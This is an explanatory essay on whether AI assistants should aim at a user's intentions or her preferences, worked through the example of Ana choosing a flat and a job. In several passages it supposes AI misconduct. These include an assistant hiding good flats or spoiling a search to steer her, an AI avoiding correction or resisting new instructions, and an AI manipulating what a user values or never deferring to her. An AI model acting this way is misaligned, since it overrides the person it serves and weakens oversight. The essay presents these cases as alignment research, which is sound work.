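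The game also gives the person a reason to teach. Suppose θ is 0.49, and the robot assumes that the person makes whatever is worth most at that moment. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone working alone would make the staples. The robot would then make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes the mixed batch, worth 50. Ana does something similar when she shows the assistant the kind of kitchen she likes by saving a flat she could never afford. An assistant that treated everything she saved as a flat she wanted to rent would misjudge her preferences.

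In an assistance game, an assistant helps a person without being able to see their goal. For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the computer game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, predicts the house and the player's next actions, and uses those predictions to plan ahead. When it had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

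Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. In simulations, it built about a quarter of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. But the researchers gave each player a particular house to build, so the experiment shows that an AI can discover a hidden goal that is already complete, whereas Ana's goal is often incomplete. Laidlaw and colleagues only outline how to apply the method to language models, by having a second model play a user with a hidden task.

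*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first efficient learning methods with a performance guarantee. Over many rounds, the person and the assistant together earn on average at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The person's preferences may vary from round to round, but they are set before play begins, so the assistant can't influence them. The assistant also sees the reward from each round, whereas Ana's assistant would have to work it out from her reactions.

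### Stating preferences or showing them

An assistant can learn Ana's preferences from what she says about them or from her past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two in an experiment with 267 people. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Participants could earn a bonus from the agents' choices, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the 13 choices and another received the instructions. Each copy then predicted the person's choices from 13 new pairs.

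| What the predictor had to go on | New choices predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65 |
| The person's written instructions | 71 |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73 |
| The 13 choices | 74 |
| The 13 choices, in a standard economic model | 75 |

Past choices did better than the participants' written instructions, but by less than half a question out of 13. Just two past choices from the harder questions worked as well on average as the instructions. A written description can apparently convey the same information as the choices, since Claude's did about as well as the choices it was based on, but the participants found it hard to write one. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546.

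Results varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of participants, instructions worked better for 28 per cent, and neither worked better for the rest. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56 per cent picked the agent that suited them more, which is not reliably better than chance. When an agent had both choices and written instructions and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. Ana could therefore give two assistants the same information and get different decisions.

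The experiment measures how well an agent predicts what people will choose, which favours past choices if people keep making the same mistakes. An agent that learned a person's bad habit and repeated it would score well. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue against training AI on observed behaviour, partly because people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. Ellis and Huang also acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when statements and choices diverge, for instance because the person gives too much weight to the present. If Ana says she wants to save money but keeps choosing expensive flats, the assistant can't determine from their result which to believe.

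### Why aim at preferences?

Preferences are useful mainly because they cover situations for which nobody gave instructions. Suppose Ana has decided to move, and a landlord offers the assistant two similar flats while she is unreachable. One costs 1,150 pounds a month with a two-year lease, and the other costs 1,190 with a lease she can end at any time. She has never mentioned leases, but she pays extra for train tickets she can change and a phone contract she can cancel. From this, the assistant estimates that being able to end the lease is worth 60 pounds a month to her, which is more than the 40-pound difference in rent, so it takes the second flat.

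How well this works depends on why she made those earlier choices. If she bought flexible tickets only because her mother was ill that year, the purchase is weak evidence of what she would want in a lease. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it, and that an AI that doesn't know those reasons is unlikely to extend the ranking to new cases as the person would wish. They accept that preferences can be a suitable target for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality or time against comfort.

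There is also a moral argument. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a traditional view in economics and philosophy that people's lives go better as more of their preferences are satisfied. If that is right, an AI that satisfies Ana's preferences makes her life better. The assistant also doesn't need its own theory of a good life, because it can rely on hers.

### Objections to a perfect ranking

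Suppose Ana ranks every option, never changes her mind, and has an assistant that knows her ranking exactly. Satisfying her preferences could still harm her. If she has a gambling problem and would rather spend her evenings in a betting shop than anywhere else, an assistant that aims to satisfy her preferences should put a flat above a betting shop at the top of her list when she looks for a home, even if she never mentioned gambling. Her right as an adult to run her own life is a good reason not to stop her, but it doesn't show that the flat is good for her, which the moral argument for satisfying preferences depends on. It also gives the assistant no reason to look for betting shops on her behalf.

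People may also learn to want very little. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that preferences adapt to what is available. Imagine that Ana has spent ten years in cold, damp rooms because she could afford nothing else, and has stopped caring about warmth. She now has money, but she still prefers a cold flat at 700 pounds to a warm one at 750. Every method of learning her preferences, whether from what she says, how she compares options or what she has done, gives this same correct answer, so better measurement won't help.

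This objection is hard to apply in practice because some people who want little have chosen to live that way. Someone who deliberately gave up comforts could rank the flats the same way Ana does. The two would differ in how they came to that ranking, which a utility function over flats doesn't record.

A different objection to ratings is that someone who judges which of two answers is better may be judging its quality as an answer, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "goodness-of-a-kind", rather than saying what they want. A vegetarian can say which of two beef recipes is better and want neither. The people who compared the robot clips in 2017 worked from a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and their answers showed how well the robot had done it, not whether anyone wanted a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people rating language models may also prefer longer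 answers, or confident answers that are wrong.

A reward model trained on such ratings may therefore be able to recognize good advice about a job offer but not predict whether Ana would prefer to take the job. This problem is easier to fix than the other two, at least for flats, because the assistant can ask Ana which one she would rather live in. It is harder to find a comparison that captures what she wants from an assistant over several years.

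### Informed preferences and their cost

The usual fix is to aim at informed preferences. The AI estimates what the person believes and how they think, then works out what they would choose with better information and more time. This works well when a preference rests on a simple factual mistake, as with Ana's liking for the street with the freight trains.

The first problem is that nobody can observe these preferences. Ellis and Huang could check their agents against real choices, but no record exists of what Ana would choose if she knew everything relevant. If the assistant tells her that she would agree with it on reflection, she has no easy way to prove it wrong. When time allows, it can avoid this by telling her about the trains and letting her choose. It can't do that for hundreds of small decisions, so for those it has to rely on its own estimate of what a better-informed Ana would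 choose.

The AI also needs a standard of good reasoning, and people disagree about what that is. Suppose Ana prefers a certain 30 pounds to an 80 per cent chance of 45. If she maximises expected utility, and winning nothing has a utility of 0, then

u(30) > 0.8 × u(45), and so 0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(45).

She should therefore also prefer a 25 per cent chance of 30 pounds to a 20 per cent chance of 45. Many people choose the other way. Three-quarters of Ellis and Huang's participants showed at least one inconsistency of this general kind. This pattern could be an error the assistant should correct, or a real preference for certainty it should respect. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study from the 1970s in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a related puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An assistant that chooses Ana's insurance would have to take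 a side in this dispute.

Informed preferences also don't solve the problem of adaptation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that preferences which have adapted to a harsh environment are neither more nor less informed than the ones they replaced. Ana may know exactly what a warm flat costs and what it is like to live in one, and still choose the cold one. If she had to spend a winter in the warm to count as fully informed, that winter might also change her preferences, and the assistant would then be choosing a flat for the person she might become.

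## When do intentions and preferences call for different actions?

For most tasks, an assistant does the same thing whether it aims at what its principal intends or at what they prefer. If Ana plans to view a flat on Tuesday and would like to see it, the assistant books the viewing either way. The two aims can call for different actions because intentions and preferences have different structures.

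On Bratman's account, a person who forms an intention settles on one course of action until they reconsider it. Preferences come in degrees and can cover options Ana has never considered, such as a houseboat. They can also change without her deciding anything, as when a week of rain makes the walk to the station less appealing.

A little notation shows when this matters. On the usual view, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise, a preference-aligned AI should satisfy its principal's preferences as fully as it can. Let u be Ana's utility function, A everything the assistant could do, and S the smaller set of actions that fit what she has asked for and planned. Then, roughly,

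preference-aligned AI: choose the action in A with the highest u  
intention-aligned AI: choose the action in S with the highest u.

The two act differently only when the best action in A lies outside S. Since S is part of A, an AI that knew u perfectly would do at least as well by Ana's own ranking choosing from A as choosing from S. Any reason to aim at intentions must therefore come from the AI's mistakes about u, or from something that u leaves out.

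### Four cases

| Case | Intention-aligned AI | Preference-aligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI thinks Ana would be happier staying where she is | Finds her a flat and tells her what it thinks | Tries to get her to stay, if she prefers to live where she will be happier |
| Her chosen means defeats her own end | Tells her and lets her change the plan | Switches to a means that works |
| She would welcome a benefit she has not requested | Mentions it | Secures it |
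| She feels like dropping a plan she made calmly | Keeps to the plan until she cancels it | Depends on which preference counts |

Suppose Ana has moved twice before, and her old messages suggest that she was lonely for a year each time. The assistant concludes that she would be happier staying. This belief about her well-being bears on her preferences only if she prefers to live where she will be happier. If she does, a preference-aligned assistant has a reason to keep her where she is. It could argue for staying, but it could also leave the best flats off the shortlist, and the definition of its target doesn't by itself rule that out. An intention-aligned assistant looks for good flats because she wants somewhere to live if she goes. It also mentions the loneliness, which is relevant to a decision she hasn't made yet. If the assistant is right about her, this restraint may lead to another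 bad year for her. But its evidence is weak, since people may write to their friends more when they are lonely.

In the second case, Ana tells the assistant to save her money by renting in an outlying town at 900 pounds a month. With a season ticket at 340, the total is 1,240, while a flat within walking distance of the office costs 1,150. Her plan includes saving money as well as renting in the town, so neither assistant should simply carry out the instruction. The intention-aligned assistant shows her the figures and lets her choose. The preference-aligned one, if it can sign for her, takes the flat near the office. This saves her 90 pounds a month and she doesn't have to discuss it, but the flat may not be what she prefers if she also wanted to live by the sea.

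A preference-aligned AI can do much worse if it mistakes a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

They then show how much harm a small confusion of this kind can do. Their model has three states, which we can picture as waiting for a suitable flat, viewing it, and moving in. Waiting is worth 0 per step, viewing is worth −1 because it is tiring, and moving in is worth a large amount M. After moving in, the person returns to waiting, and another suitable flat comes up with a small probability ε at each step. In this example, M = 20 and ε = 1/100.

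1. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average: 100 waiting, one viewing and one moving in. It earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step.
2. The AI has learned from the person's choices that viewing is worth +1, when it is really worth −1.
3. By the AI's reckoning, the full cycle earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. Viewing for ever earns 1 per step.
4. The AI therefore arranges endless viewings. The person really gets −1 per step, the worst result possible in the model.

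Training on comparisons can produce this confusion, because people judge a stretch of behaviour partly by what they expect to follow it. The theorem covers only this model. Ana would notice endless viewings within days, but she would take longer to notice an assistant that kept building up her savings without regard to what she was saving for. An intention-aligned AI can make the same mistake, but a plan at least records what each step is for, and the assistant can ask her.

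The case for aiming at preferences is strongest when the assistant can provide a benefit the user didn't request. For example, the assistant finds that Ana's old energy supplier owes her 180 pounds, which she can claim by filling in a form. A preference-aligned assistant fills it in, while an intention-aligned one tells her about it, so she has to attend to it herself and loses the money if she misses the deadline. The same reasoning can justify much larger interventions. In a comment on *Problems with instruction following as an alignment target* (2025), by the alignment researcher Seth Herd, a reader imagines asking an AI for coffee. An AI that took the most initiative might rearrange the person's life so that they slept better and no longer wanted coffee.

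Finally, suppose that on Sunday Ana arranged six viewings for the following Saturday. On Saturday it is raining, and she writes to a friend that she can't face them. She hasn't decided to cancel, so an intention-aligned assistant that sees the message keeps the appointments and perhaps asks whether she still wants to go. If she tells it to cancel, it does, even if cancelling is unwise. A preference-aligned assistant has to decide whether to serve the preference she had on Sunday or the one she has now. Another commenter on Herd's essay gives the example of someone who keeps trying and failing to stop smoking. An assistant that does this person's shopping has to treat either the smoking or the attempts to stop as the mistake. Asking what the smoker has decided would help, but less so if they keep changing their decision.

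### Mistakes that the principal can correct

Herd argues that aiming an AI at what a person wants it to do now is easier and safer than aiming it at their full values. He calls this instruction-following. The AI does what its principal means and checks when that is unclear, so his target is close to intention alignment. He writes about AI that could eventually outthink its users, and about values in general rather than one person's preferences, but his argument applies here too.

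The AI will misunderstand people. If it acts on its own understanding of Ana's preferences, that understanding needs to be right, including the parts they have never discussed. An AI that follows her instructions can manage with a rougher understanding, because she can specify what she means in as much detail as she likes, and it can ask about the rest. When it gets something wrong, she can tell it to stop.

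Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) explains why slight errors can do so much harm when an AI aims at long-term values. He calls an AI corrigible if it helps people stay informed, correct its mistakes and remain in control. Suppose an AI accepts correction only because correction usually serves the values it has learned. If those values differ slightly from the person's, correction will sometimes work against the AI's values, and the AI and the person then become adversaries. For example, if Ana's assistant is sure that she is wrong about moving, it has a reason to avoid her objections.

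The number of options also matters, as a commenter on Christiano's essay points out. An AI that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overrated. Suppose the options are all equally good for Ana, and the assistant's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. On average, it will overrate its choice by about 1.5 points if it chooses among 10 flats, and by about 3.2 points if it chooses among 1,000 ways of rearranging her life. Its errors would probably also be larger for plans unlike anything she has done before. So a wider search could find Ana something better than she had planned, but it is also more likely to make the assistant overconfident.

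Herd has become less optimistic about his own proposal. An AI whose top priority is completing its latest instruction has a reason to resist the next one. If it has been told to fetch coffee, for example, it can't do so if somebody changes its goal. He suggests a ranked list of standing orders: shut down when told to, stay open to new instructions, and only then complete the current task. He admits that this looks like a clumsy hack. He also expects developers to keep training models to refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, and can't predict how an AI that remembers and reasons about its goals would reconcile all these aims.

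Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, argue that the AI's overriding objective should be to give the people it serves the power to guide, correct and control it. Herd thinks this is probably the better target, but doubts developers will adopt it.

He also concedes that alignment with values would be better if anyone could achieve it. In the notation above, an AI with the correct u loses nothing by choosing from A. It would claim the refund and never propose a houseboat to someone who would hate one. Herd hopes people will use instruction-following AI to help work out how to build such a system.

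### The case against intent alignment

*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that making powerful AI do what its users intend might even raise the risk of a global catastrophe. It reasons that many people with conflicting intentions would have such AIs, which would act on those conflicts faster than human institutions could settle them. It proposes aligning AI with democratically chosen values instead.

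Most of this argument doesn't apply when there is only one principal, because it depends on conflicts between people. But the essay's author adds a point in the comments that still applies, which is that the goals an individual gives an AI are far less comprehensive, and less carefully drafted, than the values a society could agree on. Ana typed her request in ten seconds, and a very capable AI might do a great deal based on it.

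A commenter replies that intentions contain more than people put into words. Someone who asks an AI to clone a strawberry also intends it not to harm their health or disrupt traffic. The reply is right when the person really holds such conditions. Ana, for example, would object if the assistant got her a flat by having the current tenant evicted. But not everyone holds them and, as the author answers, some people intend to cause harm.

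In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that an AI that succeeds when people get what they intend will tend to change what they intend, because some intentions are easier to satisfy. This objection applies fully to an AI that serves one person. Ana's assistant could meet all her requests by steering her towards ones it can easily meet, until she considers only the three neighbourhoods it usually shows her. Mitelut and colleagues expect the reply that nobody intends to lose control of their life, so an AI that follows intentions would already avoid this. They answer that the AI must treat people's long-term control over their lives as a separate and primary goal.

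Their argument assumes that the AI maximises something, and they trace the problem to trying to fulfil human preferences. The argument therefore counts at least as strongly against a preference-aligned AI. An AI aligned in Christiano's sense would not deliberately lower Ana's ambitions, because she doesn't want it to. But it could still narrow her choices by accident, and it might not notice if it attended only to her current intentions.

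### Does the distinction collapse?

Gabriel observed that an AI can't infer an intention without knowing something about preferences. One of Herd's commenters goes further, suggesting that perfect instruction-following may be the same thing as alignment with the principal's values. "Do what I mean" becomes "do what my values imply that I mean", and an AI that understood those values perfectly and acted on them would in effect share them. Herd agrees that the two lie on a continuum and would be the same in a perfect system. But he argues that nobody will build a perfect system, and that an imperfect instruction-follower tolerates errors better.

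Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) argues that the problem appears well before perfection. In its example, an ageing billionaire is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews, and asks his valet for the family photo albums. He won't get through them all, so the valet can influence the will by choosing which photos go on top. A representative selection seems fair, but the billionaire might say that he cares only about kindness when the valet knows that he also likes flattery. Or he might want to give the money to charity and ask the valet to teach him what makes a charity good, in which case almost anything the valet says will shape what he values.

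Armstrong doubts that a list of forbidden tricks would solve this, since a very persuasive AI could get the same result through a pleasant and honest-seeming conversation. He concludes that one has to compare the billionaire's decision with the one the billionaire ideally ought to reach. To do that, the AI would have to work out most of the billionaire's values, and it might as well then act on them directly.

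Christiano replied in the comments that a user can ask the AI what it is trying to do. If it admits that it is trying to make the user believe something, the user can tell it to stop. If it lies about its aim, that would be a more blatant failure. The researcher Wei Dai answered that an honest AI might overrate certain kinds of argument and persuade its user of something false. Once persuaded, the user would no longer object. Christiano accepted that this could happen. He wants the AI to help people think in the way they currently want to be helped, and doesn't expect it to prevent every moral error.

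Armstrong's argument is convincing for requests like the one about charity, where the person asks for help deciding what to value. It is weaker for errands. The assistant can list flats under 1,200 pounds with a working kitchen without a theory of what Ana ought to want, though it still has to choose an order for the list.

Aiming at preferences can also lead to the same actions as aiming at intentions, because people have preferences about how far an AI should act unasked. Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* that an AI which serves a person's short-term preferences will switch off when they press the off button, because they prefer that it should. An AI needs only a rough model of people to predict that they don't want to be lied to. If Ana dislikes interference, a preference-aligned assistant that knows this will often behave like an intention-aligned one.

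How often depends on how strongly she dislikes it. Return to the refund of 180 pounds, and suppose the assistant is 90 per cent sure that she would welcome the claim. Otherwise it would restart a quarrel with a former flatmate, which she would pay 200 pounds to avoid. She would also pay 30 pounds not to have the assistant act without asking. The expected value of claiming unasked is

0.9 × 180 − 0.1 × 200 − 30 = 112 pounds.

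Asking first is worth 0.9 × 180 = 162 pounds, less a few minutes of Ana's time, so a preference-aligned assistant asks if it can. If the deadline is midnight and she is asleep with her phone off, it makes the claim, because claiming is worth 112 pounds and doing nothing is worth zero. It would hold back only if avoiding interference were worth more than 142 pounds to her. An intention-aligned assistant doesn't claim the refund unless her wider plans or a standing instruction cover it.

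A preference-aligned AI treats the lack of a request as a reason not to act, which a large enough benefit can outweigh, whereas an intention-aligned AI won't act without a request, whatever the benefit. If a preference-aligned assistant thinks that staying in her present city is worth 20,000 pounds to Ana, it may spoil her search for a flat elsewhere even if she strongly dislikes interference. The two kinds of AI would always agree only if Ana ranked being left to decide above everything else and the assistant knew it.

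*Some subtypes of taskishness / corrigibility* (2026) similarly distinguishes two kinds of AI that accept correction. One does what people asked and "only that thing", leaving alone anything else it might be mistaken about. The other asks questions, avoids large changes and shuts down on request because it has worked out that people prefer this. The two may behave identically for years, but only the second loses its reason to accept correction if its estimate of people's preferences goes wrong.

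The remaining difference is largely one of degree, which Christiano describes in *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*. At one extreme, an AI learns a person's preferences about the very long term, and may spend months on goals they would never have set themselves. At the other, it learns what they are trying to do now, such as arranging an appointment without inconveniencing anyone, and corrects only errors they would recognise. Christiano grants that a very capable AI could make much better long-term plans than people can, and that the narrow approach may seem to waste this ability. He thinks the narrow approach can achieve more than it appears to, because people's present goals include understanding what they want and staying in control of their AI. An assistant could use all its ability to pursue those goals and still leave Ana to decide whether to move.

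## What should the AI do when the person has no settled preference?

While Ana decides whether to move, her assistant keeps facing smaller decisions that depend on her choice, such as whether to pay a deposit in the new city or renew the lease on her current flat. It could ask whether she prefers the new job or her current one. If she says she doesn't know, she could be in any of three states, and each calls for a different response.

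### Indifference, ignorance and a gap

If Ana is indifferent, she judges the two jobs equally good. People are often indifferent between things that are nearly identical, such as two flats with the same layout on the same floor. When they are, the assistant can pick either.

She may instead have a preference that she hasn't recognised. Someone who tosses a coin and feels disappointed by the result learns something about their preferences. Or she may lack a fact that would give her a preference, such as whether the new job involves working weekends. An assistant can help by finding out facts or giving her time.

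Or she may have a preferential gap. She knows what both jobs involve, has thought about them for weeks, and still ranks neither above the other. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother. Even if he had known exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him, he might still have found the choice hard, because he had no settled way of weighing one against the other.

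Wang notes that a minority of philosophers think such choices are hard only because people don't know something. The dispute matters less to an assistant than to a philosopher, because Ana and the assistant can't use an answer that neither of them can find.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose the new employer adds a signing bonus of 500 pounds. Ana would rather have the new job with the bonus than without it, but the bonus doesn't settle her choice between the two jobs, so no single utility function represents her preferences.

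1. She doesn't prefer either job to the other, so neither can have the higher number. A utility function would have to give them the same one: u(new) = u(present).
2. She prefers the new job with the bonus to the same job without it, so u(new + 500) > u(new).
3. Therefore u(new + 500) > u(present), which means that she prefers the new job with the bonus to her present job.
4. She has no such preference, so the function misrepresents her.

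The argument rules out indifference, because any small advantage would settle a choice between equals. But Ana may still have a preference she hasn't realised. If she prefers her present job by a wide margin, 500 pounds won't change her mind either.

She might also be unable to detect small differences in value. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, distinguish this limited discernment from a true gap in preferences. Suppose she notices only differences of more than one point, and her present job is worth 5 to her, the new job 4.4, and the new job with a bonus 5.6. She notices the 1.2 points the bonus adds, but neither version of the new job seems better or worse to her than her present one. A second bonus would raise the new job to 6.8, and she would then prefer it. If she is still as undecided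 after two or three bonuses, limited discernment of this simple kind can't explain it.

### Several utility functions instead of one

The usual formal repair gives the person a set of utility functions. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, trace it to the economist Robert Aumann, who proposed a theory of this kind in 1962. If U is the set, then, roughly,

the person prefers A to B exactly when u(A) > u(B) for every u in U.

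Where the functions rank two options differently, the person has a gap. For Ana, two functions are enough. Suppose the new job scores 8 out of 10 for her career and 3 for her life at home, and her present job scores 4 and 7. The function u₁ gives career a weight of 0.6 and home life 0.4, and u₂ reverses the weights. Each 500 pounds adds 0.1 to an option's value under both functions.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ | Average |
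|---|---|---|---|
| Present job | 5.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| New job | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| New job + £500 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| New job + £5,000 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

The new job is better by u₁ and worse by u₂, and a bonus of 500 pounds doesn't change that. A bonus of more than 4,000 pounds makes it better by both, so Ana prefers it with a bonus of 5,000. Even a smaller bonus makes the new job better by both functions than the same job without one, so the assistant can bargain for a bonus on her behalf before she has decided whether to take the job.

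The last column averages the two utility functions, which is a mistake because Ana has no single utility function. Averaging would make sense if she had one and the assistant was unsure which of the two it was. The average treats the gap in her preferences as a tie, so a difference of 500 pounds would be enough for the assistant to conclude that she should move to another city.

To avoid this, Wang suggests building an AI with several reward models, each with slightly different weights, that treats one option as better only when all the models agree. Wang borrows the idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members have different rankings. Wang doesn't test whether the design is feasible, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one model. Someone must also decide how far the weights may differ.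 If the range is too wide, the AI will find gaps in Ana's preferences almost everywhere, and if it is too narrow, the AI will attribute preferences to her that she doesn't have.

An AI may be able to learn the range of a person's preferences from their choices. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two utility functions, who could select both options when the functions disagreed about which was better. Their program recovered the shape of both functions from 100 choices, well enough to reproduce those choices. But they told the program in advance that there were two functions, and the simulated person never confused lacking a preference with lacking knowledge.

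### Chang on parity

As Wang describes her view, the philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that people in Ana's position have discovered that their options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. All the reasons for each job, taken together, may not make either job better or the two equal. The jobs are similar in value, but there is no exact rate at which a better career makes up for less time with friends.

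Chang and Wang agree that a person can resolve such a choice by deliberating, even without learning new facts. Ana might decide to be someone who puts her work first for a few years, and so form a preference for the new job that she didn't have before.

Chang and Wang disagree about whether to settle such choices by tossing a coin. Chang holds that there is always something wrong with picking arbitrarily between options on a par, and concludes that a machine facing such a choice should stop and wait for a person. Wang thinks a coin toss is a good way to choose between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, and points out that a self-driving car can't hand every hard choice to its passenger. Wang seems right about holidays, but both have reason to want someone facing a choice like Ana's to make it herself, because tossing a coin would deprive her of the chance to work out what she wants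 her life to be like.

### How common are gaps?

Nielsen and Rigotti looked for gaps in people's preferences by asking 639 participants to compare 50 pairs of simple gambles each. In a typical pair, one gamble paid $9 if a dictionary's word of the day was not a verb and $11 if it was, while the other paid $14 if it was not and $2 if it was. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer that they didn't know. The researchers used the answers to estimate each person's preferences, and based any bonus on the choice this estimate predicted the person would make in a new question. They left the "don't know" answers out of the estimate, so participants had no reason to guess.

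Thirty-nine per cent of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. Most people evidently distinguished this answer from indifference. When the two gambles were identical, 93 per cent ranked them the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. They also tended to say "don't know" when the gambles were very different and "exactly the same" when they were more alike.

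Some of these answers could have come from not knowing how often the word is a verb. To check, the researchers gave about 300 new participants the exact probability, and 37 per cent still reported at least one gap, so better information about the odds hardly helped. But missing information can produce the same answer. When the researchers hid some of the payments or wrote them as complicated sums, the share who said "don't know" at least once rose to 76 per cent. When Ana says "I don't know", an assistant should first check whether she is missing a fact.

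Forcing people to choose made them less consistent. When participants answered the same questions with only the first two answers available, 4.0 per cent of their choices violated transitivity. When they were free not to choose, the figure was 1.7 per cent for strict preferences and 3.3 per cent with indifference included. They also reversed 14 per cent of the strict preferences they had stated. These reversals were most frequent on the questions where other participants said "don't know", so Nielsen and Rigotti suspect that many of them come from gaps in people's preferences that they don't know they have. If every reversal counts as a gap, 98 per cent of participants had at least one, but some reversals would be simple mistakes.

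Estimates of how many people are undecided vary widely with the method. Earlier experiments that Nielsen and Rigotti review found some kind of indecision in anywhere from 10 to 87 per cent of people. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half the subjects behaved as one theory of incomplete preferences predicts. In an experiment with headsets, 35 per cent of people paid a small sum to postpone their choice. According to *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), incomplete preferences explain the behaviour of most of them better than utility maximisation does. By contrast, in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), 138 people could choose several items from each of 50 menus of consumer goods, and most came close to maximising a utility function with at least one real indifference.

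A single ranking may therefore approximate a person's preferences well when an assistant does their shopping. Jobs in different cities differ in more ways than headsets or gambles over a few dollars do. Nielsen and Rigotti expect people's preferences to have more gaps when choices are complex, but their experiment doesn't measure how many more.

### What a forced choice hides

People who train AI on comparisons usually have to pick one of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues show what happens when a person with a gap has to do this. They assume that the person combines the two functions with a weight w, which varies from one occasion to the next:

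w × u₁ + (1 − w) × u₂.

If Ana had to name the better job every morning, she would pick the new one on days when her career mattered more to her and the present one on other days. Each choice would make sense, but a reward model with one score per option can account for the changes only as random errors. If w varies evenly around one half, the model learns scores close to the average in the table, which makes Ana look indifferent and careless.

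This can also stop an AI from consulting her. Benavoli and colleagues analyse a game in which a robot can act, do nothing, or let the person decide. Suppose the assistant is certain that the new job with the 500-pound bonus is worth 5.6 to Ana and her present job 5.5. On the Bradley-Terry formula, she would pick the better one only 52.5 per cent of the time. Acting for her is worth 5.6, while letting her decide is worth

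0.525 × 5.6 + 0.475 × 5.5 ≈ 5.55.

By this calculation, asking Ana would make her slightly worse off, because she might choose wrongly. The researchers prove that a robot that is certain of someone's utility function never does best by deferring to them if they appear to make errors. In 1,000 simulated cases, a system that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never let them decide.

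They propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable, and having the AI learn several utility functions from the answers. If the person is rational, the AI then can't do better by acting or doing nothing than by letting them decide. The pairs of robot clips that Christiano and colleagues left out of their data might have contained evidence of options that people couldn't compare.

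Wang raises three problems for AI systems that choose by optimising. The most serious for Ana is that her choices are unreliable evidence of her values. If she picks Lisbon, she may prefer it, she may have picked it arbitrarily, or she may have had no preference until she thought about it, and her choice looks the same in each case. Wang doubts that questionnaires could distinguish these cases, since most people don't have the concept of incommensurable options. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants were better at telling a gap from indifference than Wang's doubt suggests, but the experiment with hidden payments shows that they used the same answer for gaps and for ignorance.

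Wang also argues that there may be no correct set of precise weights, in which case any method that needs one cannot work. The third problem is that people may distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard. This is less serious, because Wang concedes that people have long let ordinary software make choices for them without expecting it to hesitate.

Language models complicate Wang's case, because they can readily say that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang replies that the model is then predicting text, not weighing the options. Even if that is right, a model that correctly predicts that Ana will find the choice hard can tell her so and leave it to her. It matters more whether the model still leaves the choice to her when it is booking viewings and paying deposits.

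Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that an AI might reliably promote some outcomes over others before the person has formed a preference between them. One of their examples is an AI that influences people into particular careers because its design makes it treat those careers as best. An assistant that had scored the new job at 5.6 could do this to Ana without discussing her career. It might book the viewings, let the lease on her present flat run out, and arrange her week around the move, until staying was the option that took effort.

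### Can someone exploit Ana's gaps?

If gaps in preferences were irrational, an assistant might help Ana by filling hers. The main argument that they are irrational is a version of the money pump. Suppose she has accepted the new job with the 500-pound bonus.

1. Her present employer asks her to stay. She doesn't prefer either option, so nothing in her preferences forbids the change, and she withdraws her acceptance.
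2. The new employer offers her the job again, this time without the bonus. Again she has no preference, so she may accept.
3. She now has the new job without the bonus, which is worse by her own ranking than what she started with.

The stamp collector with circular preferences wanted every trade she made, but Ana doesn't want either of these trades, so she can avoid the loss by turning one down. Her preferences still permit a sequence of choices that is certain to leave her worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses an argument of this kind to defend completeness.

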